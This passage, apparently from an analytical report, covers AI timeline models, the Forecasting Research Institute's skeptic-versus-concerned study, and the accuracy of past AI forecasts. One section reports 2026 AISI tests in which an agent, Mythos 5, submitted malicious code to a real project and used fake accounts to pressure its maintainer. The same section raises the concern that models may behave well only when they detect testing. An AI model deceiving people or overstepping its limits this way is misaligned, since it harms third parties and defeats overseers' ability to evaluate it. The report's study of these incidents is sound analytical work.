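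An important input is how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The group originally estimated this using METR's time horizon. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, largely because of new measurements. He had also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one. This second change was a judgment about how to interpret the measurements, made because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

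Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to set the requirement, based on AI companies' revenue and on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They prefer uplift and illustrate it with a simple model. It assumes that the gain from AI, uplift minus one, doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder at 20:

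5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives other dates:

| Changed input | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from the staff surveys after a correction | November 2027 |
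| Required uplift of 32, the full model's median | September 2028 |

The evidence on current uplift is poor. METR thinks its figure is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study that sometimes barred them from using it. Anthropic's employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo chose five months over 3.5 months partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt believed growth was slower.

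The three forecasters also disagreed when they used the full model and their own judgment. In August, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. The dates by which they thought it 90% likely ranged from April 2030 to October 2070. They assumed in all of these forecasts that developers go as fast as they can.

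The model did badly within three months. Lifland and colleagues estimated in November that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given a speed-up that large by then less than a 4% chance. When the group kept only the simulated histories that matched the new estimate, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring the histories to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 made the date later, because it implied slower growth. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

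The 1.7 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so the uncertainty in that assessment also applies to the new dates. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own index of benchmark results showed an acceleration of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

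### A simpler model, and the role of opinion

Thomas Kwa of METR objected to how much the AI Futures model depended on one of its 33 parameters. This parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last, and it could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents his alternative, which has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. If AI can do a fraction *f* of the work almost instantly and people have to do the rest, research labor speeds up by

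1 ÷ (1 − f)

Automating half of the work doubles the speed, while automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Kwa assumed that AI could do 25% to 50% of the work in January 2026. His median date for 99% automation was 2032. The result depended most on how quickly better AI leads to more automation and how fast software improvements get harder to find.

Kwa's date isn't independent of the other forecasts. He describes his inputs as "basically educated guesses", taken from other timelines models and from asking around. Carlsmith likewise drew on expert opinion for his 65% chance that APS systems become possible. When such a calculation agrees with a survey, the agreement comes partly from its inputs, so it should count for less than an independent estimate would.

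METR's measurements depend less on opinion, since an automatic check determines whether an AI has completed a task. But to turn them into a date, a forecaster has to judge how long the trend will last and what horizon is enough. Past data are little help in testing a model of AI automating its own development. Kwa would have liked to test his model against the years before 2026, but thinks he probably can't, because AI automated very little of the work before 2025.

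## Why do informed people disagree, and what evidence moves them?

Carlsmith's reviewers considered the same six premises, but their estimates still differed by several orders of magnitude. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an experiment to find out why people who know the arguments about AI risk disagree this strongly. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the experiment as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to establish what they disagree about and what would change their minds.

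The researchers recruited 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. All 11 skeptics had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of them.

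The main question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, under an unusually narrow definition. Humanity had to die out, or collapse so badly that its population stayed below 1 million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A world where billions of people lived comfortably under permanent AI rule would not count.

| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
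|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

After eight weeks, every skeptic still gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. Few of the changes in their estimates came from persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them citing how governments and the public had responded to GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. A fourth had come to think an AI takeover was more likely than a catastrophe as the study defined it. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

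Participants also estimated the chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 1% among the skeptics and 32% in the concerned group, a 32-fold difference, compared with about 170-fold for existential catastrophe. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether AI would kill the last survivors, but a large gap remains even when that question is set aside.

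### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. One, which some readers of the XPT results suspected, was that the two sides had never properly heard each other's arguments. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics read a series of essays on why AI could make this the most important century in history, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, a UK government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views.

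At the end, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists were similar. Both groups said the skeptics' case rests on how many things would have to go wrong, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how little real-world evidence supports the theory. They agreed that the case for concern includes fast progress, the difficulty of alignment, and commercial pressure to be careless.

However, a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the skeptics' list of the concerned group's arguments left out the first one on the group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. The omission is serious because this argument reverses the skeptics' main point. The skeptics may have learned the other side's individual claims without ever reasoning from its starting assumption. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against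 misunderstanding as the cause of the disagreement "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, given this omission and a sample of 22 participants.

### How to measure a crux

A second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, events before 2030 should bring them closer together. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated each participant's implied probability of a catastrophe if the event did not happen.

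In one example, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks AI is 35% likely to show a certain dangerous ability by 2030, and would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28% if it did. Her figures imply that she would lower it to 15.7% if it didn't.

The study's "value of information" is the amount by which Alice expects the answer to reduce her uncertainty. An event that would change her mind completely scores low if she thinks it will almost certainly never happen. The published figures match a standard measure of uncertainty,

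H(p) = −p log₁₀ p − (1 − p) log₁₀(1 − p)

which is zero when *p* is 0% or 100% and highest at 50%. Alice's uncertainty is 0.2173 now. It would be 0.2575 if the event happened and 0.1887 if it did not, so she expects it to be

0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1887 ≈ 0.2128

The question's value to her is the difference, about 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would remove the whole 0.2173, so the question gives her about 2% of what certainty would. That was typical of the better questions for the concerned group.

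Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance has an uncertainty of 0.0034, measured as base-10 entropy, which is about a seventieth of the figure for someone at 25%. The skeptics therefore could not expect to learn much from the answer to any question. A person at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that evidence will move her to 1%, because her current estimate must equal the average of her possible future estimates, and 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

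A related measure, the "value of discrimination", is positive if two people should expect to disagree less once they know the answer, and negative if they should expect to disagree more.

### The best crux

The question whose answer was expected to produce the most agreement was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant thought this 25% likely and the median skeptic 1%. It was the best crux in the study for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant.

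Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with the pair whose result was in the middle, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a positive finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, if the finding is positive | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if it is negative | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

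The geometric mean of their odds gives a positive finding a 22.2% chance, so the expected gap is

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

or one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.5 points, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which gives a reduction of 5.35%.

Discovering that AI has these abilities would push Blake and Yael further apart. They expect to converge only because years of testing will more likely find no such abilities, which would make Yael less worried. Neither expects them to settle on a view midway between their current ones.

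Even the best question does little to resolve the disagreement, for several reasons. Much could happen in the seventy years between 2030 and 2100. If one event were likely to settle the matter, the two sides would already disagree less. People also interpret the same question differently. Told that an AI resisted shutdown, a skeptic may picture a technicality in a laboratory test, while a concerned participant may picture an AI defying a government.

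The 5% is also the effect of one question for one pair. The same question would close 23% of the gap between another pair, Flint and Riley. Several surprising events in a row could reduce the disagreement by much more than 5%, but the researchers did not ask about their combined effect.

Each group would learn the most from changes of mind on its own side. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant would drop to 6%, while the median skeptic would not move. Skeptics would learn the most if the median XPT superforecaster came to put the chance of extinction at 5% or more, which would take the median skeptic to 1%. Participants probably trusted these people's reasoning and would treat a change of mind among them as a sign of good new evidence, rather than simply copying them.

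More capable AI would barely change either group's estimates. The median participant on each side would not change their estimate in response to faster US economic growth or AI that wrote best-selling apps. If AI solved novel mathematical problems, the median skeptic's estimate would be 0.12% rather than 0.10%, and the median concerned participant would be slightly less worried than if AI had failed to solve them. By their own account, AI's mathematical results in 2026 should not have moved either group much.

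### The next thousand years

The researchers found much more evidence for a third explanation, that the groups expected different things in the longer run. Both groups still thought that "powerful AI", defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, would probably exist by 2100. The median skeptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. Doubt that AI will surpass human reasoning this century therefore can't explain why the skeptics worried less.

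The groups disagreed about what would follow. Both were asked when AI will displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics said this would never happen.

The skeptics gave several reasons for a delay of centuries. Some important tasks might still require people, just as unusual traffic situations have held back self-driving cars. Robots might improve more slowly than software, and an AI without robots might struggle to control physical resources. Society might also build powerful AI but choose not to use it. The median skeptic estimated a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

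They also disagreed about what goals such an AI would have. Concerned participants argued that almost any ambitious goal gives an AI a reason to remove people, who might interfere with it or use resources it needs. Skeptics accepted that this was possible but saw no reason to think it likely. One noted that people kill cockroaches in their homes but don't try to kill every cockroach on Earth. The median probability that AI intentionally causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.02% among skeptics and 12% among concerned participants.

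The gap was much smaller over a longer period and for a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI. These included extinction, the human population falling by at least half, and average human well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When the first such outcome occurs | Skeptics, median | Concerned, median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in that time | 70% | 60% |

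The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. The skeptics gave a 30% chance of a bad outcome within a thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon trouble would come and how severe it would be.

I don't read this as near-agreement. Nobody has shown any skill at forecasting the year 2500, and some of these outcomes are far milder than extinction. Someone who expects disaster in two centuries has little reason to support emergency measures now, so the two groups could still want very different policies.

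Participants disagreed about whether very fast economic growth would be a warning sign. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median skeptic gave 2%. If that happened, ten of the 22 participants would be more worried about catastrophe, eight would be less worried and four would not change their estimates. Some thought such growth would show that people can control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

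### The burden of proof

The fourth explanation was that the participants had different views of how the world works, beyond their views on AI. The skeptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly and that detailed theories about the future tend to fail. They thought extinction would require a long series of unlikely events. The concerned group pointed out that humans wiped out many large mammals as they spread across the continents. They thought it would be surprising for a species to survive alongside a more intelligent one, and that survival would require a long series of favorable events. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim.

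Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Readers of the institute's summary questioned whether this reflects a general difference in outlook. One suggested that it follows from the position each side has to defend. No one has built an AI that could exterminate humanity, so skeptics can point to the historical record, while the concerned group needs a theory of why the future will differ. Another reader replied that this doesn't make the theory any more reliable. He said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and he considered this one's failure to persuade a group of proven forecasters strong evidence against it.

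His point has some force, but the experiment can't settle it. The superforecasters had earned their record mostly on political questions with deadlines of less than two years, and nobody knows how far that skill extends to a question about 2100. A more useful test, proposed by a third reader, is whether the concerned group also trusts multi-step arguments on other subjects. If the group trusts such arguments only about AI, that would suggest special pleading.

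### Tools and agents

The adversarial collaboration involved only 22 people, selected because they disagreed. Field surveyed a less unusual group and found a similar divide. People who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that humans can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. People who instead saw AI as an agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

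Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else.

But the correlations are weak. The strongest that Field reports between familiarity and belief is −0.30, between knowing about instrumental convergence and trusting the off switch, so familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in answers about the off switch. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name, since 51% of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge. The adversarial collaboration is further evidence against unfamiliarity as the main explanation, at least for superforecasters, because its skeptics studied the arguments for weeks and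 ended with an estimate of 0.12%.

Field also tested whether reading changes minds. He randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts: a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy on the dangers of new technologies, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterward, but too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so he could have missed a moderate effect. A five-minute reading is also a weak test of whether evidence can persuade people.

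In the LEAP forecasts that Murphy and colleagues analyzed, disagreement between forecasters accounts for 51% of the variation, and forecasters' own uncertainty accounts for 49%. About half of the variation would therefore remain even if debate brought every panelist to the same central estimate. The disagreement can still be very large. For example, a quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to earn most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%. These questions concern progress and adoption, so the proportions of disagreement and individual uncertainty may be quite different for catastrophic risk.

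### What happened in 2026

The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration said real demonstrations of dangerous behavior would move them more than theory would. In July 2026, AI agents behaved dangerously during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*, the institute ran a fictional cybersecurity scenario 122 times and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs. An agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and an OpenAI agent took two.

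In the worst incident AISI (2026) reports, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attack failed and did no harm. AISI had allowed the agents to use the internet, and Anthropic had disabled the safeguards it applies to its publicly released models.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations to find out why this happened. Mythos 5 often attacked even when it answered, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. It frequently concluded, without valid grounds, that the targets were part of the simulation. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the rate of attacks did not fall when the researchers edited the model's record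 of the task to state that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The model's invalid reasoning never led it to treat simulated people as real. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less prominent behavior in models from other developers.

Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that in Anthropic's own analysis, Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The replays began partway through the transcript, after earlier attempts at the task had failed, so the 83% figure doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 misbehaves in general. In the original tests, fewer than one run in ten involved any unsanctioned action.

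The Mythos 5 case is good evidence that a leading AI can ignore limits and deceive people to complete a task. It is weaker evidence about the skeptics' main doubt, whether AI will develop goals that give it a reason to kill everyone, because people had given Mythos 5 its goal. Someone who sees AI as a tool could conclude that a powerful tool needs better safeguards, while someone who sees it as an agent could reply that the deception was a means to an end, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts.

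XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that investigations by AISI and Anthropic both found newer models better behaved, but that the two organizations disagreed about why. The improvement should carry over to ordinary use if it comes from better training, but it may not if the models behave well because they can tell they are being tested. In that case, the good test results could hide a problem.

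The incident would not settle the study's best crux, because it did not involve an AI copying itself or resisting shutdown. It comes closer to another 2023 question, which asked whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI of their own after it showed "power-seeking" behavior. Hacking and attempts to manipulate people both counted as such behavior, and both occurred in July, but a "yes" also requires the developers to try to disable or destroy the AI. Even a clear "yes" would have left the median skeptic's estimate at only 0.20%.

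### Did the forecasts move?

Existing surveys can't show whether these events changed anyone's estimate of catastrophic risk. LEAP's experts answered in May and June 2026, just before the July tests, and the panel's next survey dealt mainly with other subjects. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) summarizes the experts' answers as a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and 2% by 2050. A later survey of the same people could use those figures as a baseline.

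Cybernews surveyed researchers in October, after the first reports of the incident, but its question differed too much from earlier ones for a comparison of the answers to reveal a moderate shift in opinion. Hubinger's warning in September also came after the tests, but there is no earlier figure from him to show whether his view had changed.

The institute's Automated AI Risk Outlook, whose forecasts Harford described, should make such comparisons easier. According to the project's page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a group of AI models researches the questions and updates its forecasts every week. The project began in September, too late for the July tests but before AISI's October report. Its forecasts can show how AI models react to news, though people may react differently.

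People also misjudge how they will react to new evidence. In 2023, concerned participants mostly said that specific AI policies would not change their estimates much, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the study because politicians had started to pay attention. Answers could also depend on how long people thought. In one question, participants considered a scenario in which AI causes two disasters by 2030, killing large and increasing numbers of people. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe to 37%. When the group spent about an hour on a similar question, the median was 17%, lower than their estimate without the disasters. Some apparently reasoned that such a warning would lead governments to act, although individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

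### The same evidence from two starting points

Suppose everyone agreed about what a piece of evidence meant. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, says

new odds = old odds × (how likely the evidence is if the danger is real ÷ how likely it is if the danger is not real)

Suppose a finding is five times as likely if AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 as it is if AI won't. That finding multiplies the odds of catastrophe by five, so it would raise the study's two final medians from 20% to about 56% and from 0.12% to about 0.6%. In odds, the first rises from 0.25 to 1.25 and the second from about 0.0012 to 0.006.

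Both people have accepted the evidence and multiplied their odds by five, yet the gap between their estimates has grown from about 20 percentage points to 55. The next table continues the calculation with more independent findings of the same strength.

| Findings | Skeptic | Concerned participant | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 55.6% | 55.0 |
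| 2 | 2.9% | 86.2% | 83.3 |
| 3 | 13.1% | 96.9% | 83.8 |
| 4 | 42.9% | 99.4% | 56.5 |
| 5 | 79.0% | 99.9% | 20.9 |

The skeptic needs more than three such findings to reach the point where the concerned participant started. Until then, an observer who looks only at percentages would think the debate was becoming more polarized. Reassuring evidence narrows the gap. A finding five times as likely if there is no danger takes the concerned participant from 20% to 4.8% and the skeptic from 0.12% to 0.02%, leaving them less than five points apart. Blake and Yael likewise expected to converge because a negative result would lower Yael's high estimate.

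In real disputes, people also disagree about how strong the evidence is. If METR found the dangerous abilities described in the study's best crux, the median skeptic's probability would rise from 0.1% to 1%, multiplying the odds by about ten. Yael's answers imply that her odds would rise by a factor of only about 1.5. She already thought the finding 31.5% likely, so it could multiply her probability by at most 1 ÷ 0.315, or about 3.2. The median skeptic thought it only 1% likely, so it could raise that person's probability by a much larger factor. Applying the two factors to the odds for the final medians gives probabilities of 1.2% and 27%, so the gap still grows, from 20 percentage points to 26.

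The 2026 tests are also not independent of each other. AISI and Anthropic analyzed the same incident, and if one weakness in training causes similar behavior in several models, each repeat observation adds less evidence than the first. A skeptic who multiplied her odds by five for every news report would be counting much of the same evidence more than once.

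## How accurate have the forecasts been so far?

Participants in the XPT answered its 172 questions in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the outcomes of 38 were known by mid-2025. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that both superforecasters and domain experts had underestimated AI progress. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group had assigned to four results.

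| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

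Giving a low probability to something that happens isn't always a mistake. But these figures are probably the chances each group gave to a result at least as good as the actual one. If so, a well-calibrated group's figures would average about 50% over many questions, and the superforecasters' were all 20.1% or lower. If the four results were independent, a calibrated group would give figures this low about once in 600 attempts (0.201⁴ ≈ 0.0016). They were not independent, because better language models raised all four, so they amount to little more than one large surprise.

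The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios would favor the experts by about 65 to 1 if the results were independent, but if they all reflect a single surprise, the evidence favors the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

Forecasters had made the same mistake a year earlier. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted future scores on MATH and MMLU. Sarma and colleagues report that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and that both gave very little probability to a MATH score as high as the actual one. AI experts were further off than superforecasters, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). By the second year, machine learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters still forecast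 scores that were too low.

### Hydrogen, carbon capture and simple rules

By contrast, XPT participants overestimated progress on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tons that year. The median forecast was 320,000 tons among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts, which were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

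The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on both AI and climate, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to rule out chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of the educated public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

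Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of no change would have been badly wrong about MATH, so that rule must have scored well on other questions. Its good score is therefore not a reason to forecast "no change" for AI.

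The participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. There is weak evidence that the medians were more accurate than the no-change rule, but they were not more accurate than trend extrapolation. Taking the median also does little to reduce error when nearly everyone errs in the same direction, as they did about AI.

### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

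The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts deserve more trust. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

With 169 people, the margin of error for a correlation near zero is about 0.15 in either direction, so a weak link could easily have escaped notice. Accuracy on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, which makes any real link look weaker:

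observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the accuracy score)

Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill rather than luck. If reliability were 0.5, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.14, which is within the margin of error. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.35, which the institute would almost certainly have detected. The result is therefore evidence against a strong link but provides little evidence about a weak one.

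It also concerns accuracy across all subjects combined, including hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. Accuracy about AI alone might be more relevant, but four closely connected results are too few to rank individual forecasters. Someone who expects every technology to advance quickly would have done well on those four and badly on carbon capture.

The tournament's best-known disagreement is over the chance of extinction from AI, for which the median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Neither the superforecasters' general record nor the experts' smaller errors in forecasting benchmarks shows which estimate is closer to the truth.

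More XPT questions come due in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and domain experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The institute also plans a similar comparison using its monthly panel. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, it says it will identify the panelists who were most accurate about AI benchmarks and look at what they believe about other topics.

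### AI researchers' forecasts from 2016

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, an analyst at the research organization Rethink Priorities checked 32 task forecasts from AI Impacts' first survey of researchers. The researchers had expected AI to manage about nine of the tasks by February 2023, and the analyst judged that it had managed ten.

The close match in the total conceals errors on individual tasks:

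| Task | Years until 50% likely, from 2016 | Judged met by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | Yes |
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 4 | No |
| Fold laundry as well as a clothing store employee | 5.5 | No |
| Write simple, readable Python code | 10 | Yes |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 10 | Yes |
| Prove new theorems that top journals would publish | 50 | No |

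AI had moved faster than expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics. Some of the apparent slowness may be because laboratories weren't interested in the tasks. The survey asked when a task would be feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it tried, but the analyst counted only public successes. For example, any laboratory that tried to master Angry Birds could probably have done so.

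The researchers' Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Someone who knew in advance that ten of the 32 tasks would succeed, and gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored about 0.21. The forecasts contained some information about which tasks would come first, because the score worsened to 0.31 when the analyst randomly shuffled them among the tasks. The score also worsened when the analyst moved every forecast date 1.5 times further away (0.26) or closer (0.29), so the dates were not systematically early or late.

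These scores depend on disputed judgments. Readers disagreed about whether AI had mastered the video game StarCraft, translation and school essays, and the analyst changed two verdicts in response. The method also rounded forecasts down to the nearest probability that respondents had given, which makes the researchers' forecasts look somewhat less accurate than they were.

The 2022 round went much worse. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, researchers surveyed months before ChatGPT's release still thought AI was years away from writing a good high school history essay or answering easily searchable questions better than an expert. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and found that the expected date had moved later for 15 of them. One reader of the 2016 scoring concluded that the earlier researchers may just have been lucky.

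### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Forecasts from a very different group came closer on benchmarks. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, collected answers from 421 people between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Most had heard of the survey through the publication AI Digest's newsletter or social media posts. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Epoch AI, a research organization, and its partners compared the forecasts with the results a year later:

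| Question, for the end of 2025 | Value at the start of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
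| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect because two errors largely canceled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 24%. That was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 from people who had answered before the announcement. People who answered afterward guessed too high, by about ten points according to Epoch AI.

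Of the benchmark forecasts, the one for Cybench was the furthest off. Some respondents thought that companies would hesitate to publish results that made their models look dangerous. The survey also gave respondents an outdated starting score, because Binksmith and colleagues didn't know when they wrote the question that a US government institute had already measured 45%.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, although these respondents were more optimistic about AI progress than nearly anyone else. Epoch AI calculates that their outdated starting figure explains only part of the error. A respondent who knew the true starting figure of about $6.4 billion and expected it to triple would have forecast $19 billion, but revenue grew 4.8 times.

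Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the seven questions, about 77% of the ranges did. The share was 87% for SWE-bench Verified but only 58% for revenue, so respondents were overconfident about the economic effects of AI, where they had less data to extrapolate from.

As in the XPT, short-term accuracy had no clear link to longer-term beliefs. People who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly more accurately than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could easily be chance. Someone can predict next year's scores well and still be wrong about how much those scores matter for automating real work.

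### A year's growth in three weeks

In its eighth wave, the LEAP panel also forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on April 20, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

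That already exceeded the public's forecast, and another 10% of growth in almost eight months would exceed the experts'. The medians were therefore almost certainly too low. Here too, people extended an older, slower trend. The experts' 3.4 hours implied a doubling time of about seven months, close to METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025. A doubling time of four months, which some forecasters were already using, would have given about 6.4 hours.

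### The Riemann hypothesis

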